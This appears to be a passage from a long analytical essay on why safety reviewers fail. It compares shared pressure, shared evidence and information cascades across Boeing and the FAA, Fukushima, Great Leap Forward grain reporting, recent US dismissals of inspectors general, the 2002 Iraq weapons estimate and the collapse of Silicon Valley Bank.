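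This was a failure of production rather than design approval, and the findings do not establish that schedule pressure caused the missing bolts. But schedule pressure was common in Boeing's factories. In a company survey four months after the accident, fewer than half of frontline manufacturing workers said that schedules had not led their team to lower its standards, according to Gulf News' *May survey results were released in a memo ahead of a hearing*.

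Congress had tried to fix delegation before the door plug came off. A December 2020 law required the FAA to approve the companies' representatives itself, protected their right to talk to the agency and allowed penalties for managers who interfered with them. In a 2021 FAA survey, 35 percent of the Boeing employees interviewed still raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, and the agency told Boeing that the company's culture seemed to stop representatives from speaking openly, according to Aviacionaldia (2021).

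After the blowout, the FAA increased its inspections and capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. The agency told Michigan Public that it had "fundamentally changed" how it oversees Boeing. OPB (2025) reported that Homendy credited Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, with many safety improvements but wanted more.

The FAA nevertheless kept delegating work to Boeing, and in 2025 it renewed the company's authority for three years. It had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began to share that work again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The next month it raised the production cap to 42. A large difference between the faults found in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's would suggest that one of them is missing something.

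### Fukushima and the higher tsunami estimates

Japan's nuclear regulator had different ties to its industry. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake sent a tsunami of about 14 metres over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water disabled most of the backup power, and three reactors melted down. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres.

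Scientists had given reasons to expect a larger tsunami. In 2002 a government earthquake research body warned that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast, including the stretch near Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake would bring water up to 15.7 metres above sea level at the plant. The ground around four of the plant's six reactors, including the three that later melted down, was at 10 metres.

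TEPCO's executives asked Japan's civil engineering society to review the method behind the estimate, a study that would take years, instead of ordering new defences. The society's tsunami committee included many people from the power companies. TEPCO did not report the 15.7-metre estimate to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

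In 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura also warned one of NISA's expert panels that TEPCO was ignoring a huge tsunami that had struck the region in the year 869. TEPCO gave NISA a tsunami estimate of about 9 metres based on that event, well above the plant's existing protection, but NISA did not require TEPCO to build anything.

The operator, the regulator and the ministry above it all had reasons to avoid a higher official estimate. TEPCO would have faced expensive construction, a possible shutdown and a stronger case for residents suing to close nuclear plants. NISA had already declared the reactors safe, so a strict new rule would have suggested that its earlier approvals were wrong. It was also part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between NISA and the rest of the ministry. Retired ministry officials often took jobs with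 the power companies, a practice known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven".

In July 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima nuclear accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It used the term regulatory capture, and found that TEPCO's greater expertise had helped the company resist or delay new rules. In one example, regulators told nuclear plant operators that they need not plan for a long loss of all power, and then asked them to write the justification.

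The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, added a broader explanation in his introduction to the English version, calling the disaster "Made in Japan" and attributing it to habits such as obedience and a reluctance to question authority. He thought other Japanese people in the same posts might well have done the same. Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who studies Japan, objected in the Financial Times that if culture is to blame, nobody has to take responsibility.

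I think Curtis was right. Okamura was also Japanese, and he questioned authority in an official meeting. TEPCO's engineers produced the alarming number, and a few identifiable executives decided what to do with it. Boeing's staff and the FAA behaved in some of the same ways in a very different culture. The incentives, which a government can change, explain more than culture does.

It is less certain that a stricter regulator would have prevented the disaster. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable to evacuees. It reasoned that a seawall designed for the predicted tsunami would probably not have kept out the real one, which was larger and came from a different direction. One judge dissented, arguing that watertight buildings could have protected the equipment. In 2025 the court upheld the acquittal of former TEPCO executives charged with criminal negligence. These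 rulings concern legal liability, and a regulator can be captured even if stricter regulation would not have prevented the disaster.

### The case for delegation

Regulators around the world delegate some certification work because manufacturers' staff know the product best. In 2018 four US aircraft manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself.

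Money would not solve the whole problem. The FAA would have to recruit most of those people from the industry, and their knowledge would become outdated once they stopped designing aircraft. Officials would also need time to learn each new system, which would delay everything, including safety improvements.

Supporters of delegation can also point to the safety record. By the FAA's count, deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation fell by 95 percent over the two decades to 2018. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. After the MAX crashes, the US transport secretary appointed a panel, which in January 2020 judged the certification system effective overall and recommended reforming the system rather than ending delegation.

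The safety record is good evidence that delegation is compatible with very safe flying, but weaker evidence that delegation causes it, because engines, pilot training and air traffic control improved over the same period. The House Transportation Committee thought the long run of success had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. FAA staff unions had warned in February 2017, a month before the agency approved the MAX, that it was unrealistic to expect a company with a large financial stake always to judge itself correctly without someone else checking.

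Japan's experience after 2012 gives some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of greater separation. The government replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which does not answer to the ministry that promotes nuclear power. In 2024 the new regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, the first such refusal under the post-Fukushima rules. But reviews that the industry had expected to take months have often taken years. One reactor at Tomari waited twelve years for approval, partly because its owner struggled to show that faults near the site were inactive. Such delays are very expensive for a company with an idle reactor, although under NISA the missing evidence might not have delayed approval.

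## Political expectations, careers and the power to dismiss reviewers

Japan's nuclear officials worked inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power, so their careers depended partly on people who did not want bad news. Politicians have similar influence over the promotions and job security of many government reviewers. If officials at every level of a reporting chain are promoted for the same good news, each has a reason to pass on exaggerations from the level below. A leader who can appoint, fund or dismiss the members of several reviewing bodies can change their decisions without persuading any of them.

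The grain reports of China's Great Leap Forward show how career incentives and fear can distort a reporting chain. In the United States, one person has gained power over many reviewers since January 2025, but the effect on their findings is much less certain.

### Why errors add up in a reporting chain

Suppose a hundred communes estimate their harvests, and each is wrong by about 10 percent. If the errors are unrelated, some are too high and others too low, so they mostly cancel out and the total is typically wrong by only about 1 percent. But if every commune reports 10 percent too much because its leaders want promotion, the total is also 10 percent too high, however many communes there are.

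The levels above can then exaggerate further. If the commune, county, prefecture and province each added only 17 percent to the figure it received, the central government would receive a figure 87 percent above the real harvest. Any of the higher levels could send someone to weigh the grain. But a county leader who exposes a commune's exaggeration also lowers his own county's total, and his superiors compare him with other county leaders who have not checked.

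### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to raise China's farm and industrial output quickly. The Communist Party had just branded nearly half a million people as "rightists" and sent many of them to labour camps and collective farms. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) notes that criticism of the state's grain policy was a main ground for the label. In the 83 counties with suitable records, government officials made up 60 percent of the victims on average. An official who doubted a harvest figure in 1958 therefore knew that saying so could bring the same punishment.

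Local officials competed to announce record crop yields, which people called "satellites". The party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, could have questioned these claims but published hundreds of articles celebrating them. In the paper, He and Wu found 1,888 high-yield figures from 865 counties, most from 1958 to 1960. Officials at every administrative level passed inflated statistics upwards. Mao had bypassed the central planners, and he needed the records to silence colleagues who opposed his plan. Reported national grain output was 88 percent too high in 1958 and 59 percent too high in 1959.

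The false reports directly left villages with less food because the state took 80 to 90 percent of each area's reported surplus. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes and needs 80. Its surplus is 20, so at 80 percent the state takes 16 and leaves 84. If local officials report a harvest of 130, the surplus appears to be 50. The state then takes 40 and leaves 60, which is too little to live on. Between 1957 and 1959, the state increased the grain it took by 40 percent while output fell by 13 percent.

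When officials could not find the grain they had reported, they accused farmers of hiding it, searched homes and withheld rations, even though the shortfall was evidence that the reports were wrong. Honesty had become more dangerous than it was at the start, because a truthful official would now have to admit that his own earlier report was false.

### Ambition, fear and fixed quotas as explanations

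Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tried to measure the effect of ambition by comparing provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternates, who ranked below them. Alternates had a lot to gain from promotion, since full members had much greater status and privileges. Full members had less reason to impress Mao, because the next step, to the Politburo, was very hard to reach. Kung and Chen used excessive grain procurement as their measure of radicalism and estimated that the excess procurement ratio was about 3 percent higher in provinces run by alternates, which corresponded to about 1.11 extra deaths per thousand people. They calculated that political rank alone could explain 16.83 percent of the excess death rate.

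These numbers are no longer safe to rely on. The American Political Science Review's editors published an expression of concern, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2023), which warned that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. The possible errors include wrongly calculated indicators and inaccurate descriptions of some statistical models. Kung and Chen told the editors that the original data are unavailable, so nobody can repeat the analysis to check.

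In *The Emperor Strikes Back*, Kung (2014) tested the idea again by comparing officials who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. These officials should be alike in most other ways, so a difference in how much grain they took is better evidence that rank mattered. He found a gap three times as large as the average gap between all alternates and all full members. This supports the career explanation, but China had fewer than thirty provinces, so very few leaders could have been close to the line.

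Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, explain the famine without relying on anyone's ambition. They found that rural areas that produced more food per person had higher death rates only in the famine years. They argue that this happened because the state set its grain quotas from expected harvests, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust when harvests failed.

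An example with invented numbers shows how this can leave people hungrier in the region that grows more food per person. The state expects a harvest of 400 kilograms per person in region A and takes 180. It expects 240 in region B and takes 20. Each region should keep 220. If both harvests are 20 percent lower than expected and the quotas stay the same, region A grows 320 and keeps 140, while region B grows 192 and keeps 172.

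The two explanations are largely compatible. Fixed quotas explain why productive areas suffered most, and false reports help explain why the government expected so much grain. But if Meng and colleagues are right, a bad harvest could have killed many people even under honest officials, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole death toll, which they put at between 16.5 and 45 million, to false reports.

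The study by He and Wu comes closest to isolating the effect of fear. Using records from 1,389 counties, they compared counties by how many people the party had purged as rightists. They counted a county as over-extracted if the state left its residents less than 165 kilograms of grain per person per year, around subsistence level. In a county with 226 purge victims, the chance of over-extraction during the Great Leap was 11 percentage points higher than in a county with 55. The model also predicted 28 deaths per thousand people in a famine year in the first county and 26 in the second.

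Productive counties also tended to have more purge victims per person, so fixed quotas could have produced some of this pattern. He and Wu therefore adjusted for each county's earlier grain production. They also checked two previous campaigns of repression that had nothing to do with grain policy, and neither predicted over-extraction or deaths. The link with false reporting is weaker. Counties with more victims were more likely to announce record yields, but this result is only just statistically significant. The study is still a working paper.

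A purge can change decisions by frightening the officials who stay or by replacing those who leave. He and Wu think fear mattered more in China, because the purge hit less than 8 percent of party members in a county on average and victims were often picked arbitrarily to meet quotas. They found no sign that it increased turnover among county party secretaries. Replacement could matter much more where a handful of people lead the reviews and one person chooses their successors.

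### The dismissal of US inspectors general

Most large US government agencies have an inspector general, who investigates fraud and waste from inside the agency but does not take orders from the agency's head on what to find. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Donald Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them at once. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the resulting lawsuit, *Storch v. Hegseth*, describes a two-sentence email that gave "changing priorities" as the reason. Agency heads then cut off the inspectors' access to computers and buildings.

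The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each removal. The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee told Trump in a letter that he had given neither, according to CBS News. Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes concluded that Trump had almost undoubtedly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them because he could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. She postponed the rest of the case until the Supreme Court ruled on a similar dispute, and the inspectors' case was still open in July 2026.

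The 30-day rule was a weak protection even before Trump ignored it. It made removals slower and more embarrassing, but presidents could still fire inspectors who displeased them.

*Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Trump had dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general and his administration had withheld money for the council through which they work together. Congress's own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had meanwhile found flaws in the system for overseeing the inspectors. In November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, to lead the GAO. A group of former inspectors general urged senators to reject him. PJ Media's *Ueland Nomination Will Test Whether Republicans Have It In Them to Confirm* (2026), a strongly partisan defence of the choice, argues that filling the vacancy is simply the president's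 job. The head of the GAO serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress, so a president influences the GAO almost entirely by choosing its leader.

### The Supreme Court's ruling on commissioners

Congress created many regulators as commissions with members from both parties and let the president remove a member only for a serious fault. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. He alleged no fault and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

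On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss those who use it on his behalf. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause.

The ruling directly covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The main exception is the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in *Trump v. Cook*, a separate decision on the same day. The justices did not settle whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials appointed by the heads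 of agencies.

In July 2026, within two weeks of the *Slaughter* decision, Trump dismissed the two Democrats left on the Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems, and its last Republican resigned, leaving the commission with no members. According to NHPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026), a White House official cited the decision and said the president could remove people who "may not be totally aligned" with the task of securing elections.

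The power to dismiss one reviewer can also affect another reviewer's job security. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal workers who have lost their jobs. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025) reported that in December 2025 an appeals court upheld Trump's removal of a board member. In March 2026 the board accepted the administration's argument that the attorney general can dismiss immigration judges without restriction. Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026) reported in June that the full Federal Circuit appeals court would review the board's decision.

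The board's members may have been protecting their own jobs, but the courts were moving in the same direction, and a board with nothing to fear could have read the law the same way.

### Reactor licensing under the 2025 order

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faces deadlines as well as the threat of dismissal. On 23 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires it to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on applications to keep an existing reactor running. The NRC can pause these deadlines only for failures by the applicant. It charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping those fees, so a review that takes too long can cost the agency money. The order also reduces the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts who check the staff's work, to the minimum the law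 requires, and gives the NRC until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules.

Three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner, who said he was dismissed without cause. The ruling in *Slaughter*, which concerned the FTC, probably applies to the NRC too, because NRC commissioners had the same legal protection as the FTC's and also issue binding rules.

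The same president now influences the staff who examine a reactor, the committee that checks their work and the commissioners who make the final decision. The NRC doesn't have to approve an unsafe design, since it can meet the deadline by refusing. The commissioners should refuse an application that still has an unanswered safety question in the seventeenth month. But they will probably approve it if pressure reverses the burden of proof, so that reviewers have to show the design is unsafe, as engineers had to before the Challenger launch.

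### The arguments for and against presidential control

The administration's main argument is that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, so a commissioner whom the president cannot dismiss is hard to hold responsible. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power among several people tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility". The U.S. Supreme Court also doubted that protected regulators are independent, because freedom from the president often makes them more obedient to Congress. This is a good point about shared pressure, because a legal protection against one powerful person does not remove a reviewer's other reasons to please people.

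In his order, Trump blamed the NRC for guarding against remote risks while ignoring the costs of having too little nuclear power. A regulator that delays a safe reactor for years also does harm, because the reactor's electricity is lost in the meantime, but nobody holds an inquiry into that loss. Reviewers could work faster by dropping useless questions as well as by ignoring important ones.

Critics reply that Congress gave these bodies great power because they were independent. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, agreed that Congress might not have given them that power otherwise. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the majority had upset more than a century of practice and had not properly explained why the Federal Reserve should be different. The ABA Journal described the removals as part of a campaign to replace perceived liberals with loyalists. Michigan Public's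 *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that Trump also dismissed Democrats from agencies that protect people from workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

The democratic argument for letting a president dismiss officials is stronger for those who make policy than for those who check facts. A president elected to build reactors has a good claim to decide how much the country spends on nuclear power, but winning an election gives him no special knowledge of whether a particular cooling system works. Policymaking and fact-checking are hard to separate in a commission that both writes the safety rules and applies them, but an inspector general mostly checks facts.

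### What has changed in the reviews so far

The clearest change is that there is less oversight. Cabinet departments' inspector general offices have shrunk by an average of 19 percent since the end of 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce (cited in Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes cancelled reports, deleted web pages and mass firings at these offices.

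A smaller office will miss more faults even if its staff are as brave as before, so these figures are not evidence that anyone has become more lenient. The same applies to the Election Assistance Commission, which lost all its leadership.

In 2026 the Interior Department's inspector general's office reportedly hired Dennis Kirk, who had co-written a chapter of Project 2025, a conservative plan for reshaping the government. *'A Fake and Fraudulent Watchdog'*, an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, quotes Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump had dismissed as the department's inspector general, as saying that the hire raised serious questions about independence. His concern is reasonable, but it is a prediction about future reports, and he lost his own job to the same policy.

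### How to test whether dismissals changed findings

To show that the power to dismiss reviewers has changed findings, researchers would need evidence that reviews became more lenient after a reviewer was dismissed, and that similar reviews elsewhere did not. Counting critical reports is not enough, because an office might publish fewer of them if the agency it reviews had improved or its own staff had shrunk.

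It would be better for outside auditors to re-examine a random sample of the programmes each office reviewed, as the engineers in Gujarat re-measured pollution. Suppose they find that inspectors general missed 20 percent of serious faults before the removals, and that the miss rate then rose to 35 percent in offices that lost their inspector general and to 25 percent in those that did not. Staff cuts or other changes across the government could explain the 5-point rise that both groups share. The additional 10-point rise in offices that lost their inspector general would be an estimate of the removals' effect, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

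This estimate could easily be too low because the inspectors who kept their jobs also heard about the email. If it made them more cautious, their caution would be included in the baseline. State auditors would be a better comparison group because the president cannot dismiss them, although their work is different. For reactors, researchers could compare the safety questions that the NRC and a foreign regulator each left unresolved in designs that both have reviewed.

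Fear of dismissal can also affect what an inspector general chooses to review. An inspector general can avoid the president's favourite projects and still write accurate, severe reports about everything else. The cancelled reports would therefore be a good place to start looking for this, because a draft may show what the staff found before someone decided not to publish it.

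## Telling shared pressure apart from shared evidence

Auditors could compare inspector general offices that lost their leader with offices that did not, but after most disasters, investigators have nothing to compare. They have one failure and several reviewers who missed it. The reviewers may have been under pressure, but they may also have used the same bad evidence or method, or each may have relied on the previous reviewer.

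### How an information cascade works

Suppose four experts review a battery in turn. Before any testing, the battery is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each expert runs their own test, which gives the right answer two times in three. They hear the earlier verdicts but not the earlier test results, and approve the battery if they think it is probably safe.

The first expert follows her own test. The second agrees if his test gives the same result. If it doesn't, the evidence is evenly balanced, and he goes with his own test. Suppose both have approved, and the third expert's test comes out unsafe. He can work out that the first two tests came out safe. With two results against one, the battery is still safe with probability 2/3, so he approves it. The fourth expert knows that the third would have approved whatever his test showed, so she learns nothing from his verdict. She is in the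 same position as he was and approves too, whatever her own test shows.

If the battery is unsafe, there is a 1 in 9 chance (1/3 × 1/3) that the first two tests are both wrong, and then everyone approves it. Adding more experts to the end of the line would not reduce that chance. If the four experts had written down their verdicts separately, all of them would have been wrong only 1 time in 81.

Economists call this an information cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) is an early account of it. The four experts had separate evidence and nothing to lose by objecting, but the group never used the last two experts' evidence. A simple remedy is for each expert to announce his test result as well as his verdict. If the third expert had done so, an unsafe result from the fourth would have split the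 test results two against two.

### Four tests for the cause

Investigators can look for four patterns that pressure, shared evidence and cascades produce to different degrees.

| Pattern | Shared pressure | Shared evidence or method | Information cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors lean one way | Yes, towards the answer that costs reviewers least | Yes, in whichever direction the evidence is wrong | Yes, in whichever direction the first reviewers were wrong |
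| Errors grow as pressure grows | Yes | No, if the evidence stays the same | No |
| Insulated reviewers dissent | Often | Rarely, if they see the same evidence | Often, if they have not heard the earlier verdicts |
| Someone recorded a warning and later dropped it | Often, with no new evidence | Rarely, because nobody saw the problem | Sometimes, because others had approved |

Errors that lean one way are the easiest pattern to find but the weakest evidence of shared pressure, because reviewers who all rely on a thermometer that reads low will also err in one direction. The evidence is stronger when reviewers were wrong about several unrelated questions and every error helped the same person, since one faulty thermometer would not cause all of those errors.

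Comparing errors at different levels of pressure is better, but it only works if the evidence stays the same, which it seldom does. If a reviewer with little to lose by objecting dissents, the evidence did not force everyone to the same conclusion, though the dissenter may just have known more about the subject.

If a warning was raised and then dropped, someone saw the danger, but it is still important to find out what happened between the two. Thiokol's managers withdrew their advice against launching Challenger within half an hour, whereas in Vaughan's account NASA had sincerely come to accept O-ring damage over several years.

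### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The agencies wrote the estimate in under three weeks because senators wanted it before they voted on the war. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

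The main errors all overstated the threat from Iraq, but they rested on different evidence. The chemical judgement relied heavily on satellite pictures of trucks, the biological one on an informant, and the nuclear one on a purchase of metal tubes. Since no single false report could have caused all three errors, a shared assumption is a possible explanation. The agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq had hidden weapons from inspectors in the 1990s. An analyst who remembered this would tend to read missing evidence as a sign of concealment.

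#### One informant behind many reports

The informant, code-named Curveball, was an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. He said he had helped build mobile laboratories for biological weapons. German intelligence would not let American officers question him and passed on about a hundred reports instead. The Robb-Silberman commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to investigate the failure, found in 2005 that the judgement about mobile laboratories rested almost entirely on his account. Several agencies agreed because they all believed the same man. In 2011 he told The Guardian that he had made the story up.

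So far this is a case of shared evidence, but some people had doubts. An American doctor who had met Curveball wrote to a CIA official in February 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell was due to describe the laboratories to the United Nations. The official replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". A CIA division chief said he had passed warnings from German intelligence to the agency's leaders, who denied receiving them.

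These exchanges are evidence of pressure on Powell's speech, but much weaker evidence of pressure on the estimate, which the agencies had finished months earlier. Another warning seems to have been dropped because of a clerical failure. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency labelled a second source on the laboratories a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his report, and the estimate still used it.

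#### The aluminium tubes and the dissents

Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy, which knew far more about centrifuges, thought the tubes were poorly suited to that use and probably meant for artillery rockets. Iraq already made a rocket with the same diameter.

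The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the Energy experts' view of the tubes and also said the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The estimate included these dissents, but its conclusions followed the CIA's view. A public version released a few days later omitted many phrases such as "we judge" and the names of the agencies that disagreed about the tubes.

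The dissenters had much the same evidence as the majority, so the evidence did not make the nuclear judgement inevitable. It is less clear that insulation from pressure explains their dissent. The Energy experts' main advantage was their knowledge of centrifuges. The Army's specialists in conventional weapons, who should have recognised rocket parts, supported the CIA, and this looks more like a technical mistake than fear of the White House.

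The Energy Department also agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, even though it rejected the main piece of evidence. According to the Robb-Silberman report, the department did not want to deny that conclusion just before a war. This is direct evidence of pressure, but only on one department's position. Neither department objected to the judgements that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

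#### How far politics shaped the estimate

In its July 2004 *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that most of the estimate's main judgements were overstated or lacked support in the underlying reports. It blamed groupthink and what it called layering, where analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying the old doubts forward. Layering works much like a cascade. The committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements on Iraq's weapons, although three Democratic senators added that it had not properly explained the climate in which analysts worked.

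The Robb-Silberman commission also found no case of an analyst changing a judgement because of political pressure, but it said analysts had worked in an environment that did not encourage scepticism. It reported that CIA analysts who pressed for a reassessment of Curveball after the invasion had to leave their unit. Neither inquiry covered how the administration had used the intelligence, which the Senate committee left for a later report.

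Paul Pillar was the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East when the agencies wrote the estimate. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006), he argued that the inquiries had looked for the wrong kind of pressure. Everybody knew that the administration was heading for war and which findings it would welcome, so nobody needed to pressure analysts directly. Analysts may adjust their judgments without noticing, and those who do notice are unlikely to admit it to a committee.

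The political scientist Robert Jervis disagreed in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006). He thought that Iraq having such weapons was the most plausible conclusion available, given how Saddam Hussein had behaved, and that better analysis would have made the estimate less certain without reversing it. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had the weapons, and American analysts had held similar views under President Clinton. The Bush administration also pressed hard for evidence that Iraq was working with al-Qaeda, but the CIA largely resisted.

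Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) relies on timing to identify pressure. Estimates of Iraq's weapons programs before 2002 were full of caveats, and he argues that the agencies dropped many of them once the administration had publicly committed itself and needed support for a war. Pressure should produce this pattern, but some of the evidence had changed too. The agencies had already raised their assessment of the biological threat in 2000 because of Curveball's reports, and they learned of the aluminum tubes in 2001.

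Jervis better explains why the agencies believed Iraq had weapons, because foreign services with no stake in Bush's plans believed it too. Those services were not a fully independent check, since governments share reports and Curveball's came from Germany. Pillar and Rovner better explain why the agencies were so certain, and Jervis himself allowed that the political climate may have contributed to that certainty. The CIA's resistance over al-Qaeda fits both accounts, because pressure should have the most effect where reviewers already half believe the answer their leaders want.

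### Silicon Valley Bank's managers and directors

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most deposits were too large for government insurance to cover, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the state regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

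The bank's managers had an incentive to play down the danger. Their pay depended on short-term earnings and the share price, with no measure of risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its 2023 review. The bank had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the managers responded by changing an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits. When the bank failed its internal tests of whether it had enough cash for a crisis, they switched to less conservative assumptions in those tests too. Meanwhile, they removed hedges that would have protected the bank against higher rates.

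Honest modelling errors should sometimes make a bank look riskier than it is. These changes are good evidence of pressure because they all protected short-term profits or made the risk look smaller, and the managers made them when the original figures had become unwelcome.

The directors had less information, because the managers' updates did not properly highlight the cash problem until November 2022. But the Federal Reserve also found that the board put short-run profits above managing risk, and one director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth, so a fuller briefing might not have changed much.

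### What KPMG knew

The accounting firm KPMG completed its audit of Silicon Valley Bank 14 days before the bank collapsed. The Democratic minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wrote *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025) after a 28-month inquiry. The report concluded that KPMG knew of at least six factors that could threaten the bank's survival and did not acknowledge them. The Federal Reserve had told KPMG of its concerns about how the bank managed risk and ran its internal audits, but KPMG decided that these concerns had no implications for its own work.

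Missing evidence is therefore a poor explanation. KPMG also had a reason to keep its client happy, since companies choose and pay their auditors. It had audited the bank for decades, and its chief operating officer made a surprise visit to a closed board meeting while the directors were considering bids from other firms. The visit is evidence that KPMG wanted to keep the account, but it does not establish that anyone softened an audit judgement for that reason. In their heading, the minority staff wrote only that the audit "raises concerns" about the firm's objectivity. KPMG has stood by its audit.

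A blind spot could explain part of the failure. In May 2022 KPMG presented Silicon Valley Bank's board with an audit plan that did not list rising interest rates as a risk. Federal Reserve supervisors, whom the bank did not pay, also failed to treat interest rates as a material risk until late that year. KPMG also audited Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, which both failed within weeks of Silicon Valley Bank. KPMG's habits could have produced similar mistakes at all three banks, even without pressure from a client. To separate the effects of habit and client pressure, researchers could compare KPMG's audits of clients that were thinking of leaving with its audits of similar clients that were not.

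### Why the supervisors were slow

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised Silicon Valley Bank on behalf of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington. Supervisors found many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems, and it had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Yet supervisors rated its management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 and did not downgrade the bank until August 2022.

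The 2023 review contains evidence for all three causes. One was a poor shared method. Supervisors commonly judged a bank's funding by its ratio of core deposits to total assets, which made Silicon Valley Bank look stable because the ratio did not reflect how large and uninsured its deposits were.

Another was deference to an earlier verdict. A new team took over in 2021, when the bank moved into the group that the Federal Reserve supervises more strictly. That November, the team found six basic weaknesses in how the bank managed its cash. But supervisors had rated the bank satisfactory in July, and staff wondered whether it would be reasonable to change the rating so soon. As in the battery example, the earlier rating led the new team to give its own evidence less weight.

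Staff repeatedly told the reviewers that, under the Vice Chair for Supervision, they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher burden of proof before acting. No written policy required this. In 2021 supervisors told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, about its information technology. They then dropped this recorded warning because they felt that policymakers would not pursue it, although they had no new evidence that the problem had gone away.

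Randal Quarles, vice chair until October 2021, replied that the review contained no evidence that the change in expectations had impeded the supervision of this bank (reported by Smith, Masters and colleagues). The dropped memorandum is evidence against that, but it concerned computers, and the bank failed because of its bonds and deposits. The delays also continued for more than a year after Quarles left the post. Supervisors took over seven months to draft a broader memorandum on the board's oversight and cash management, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

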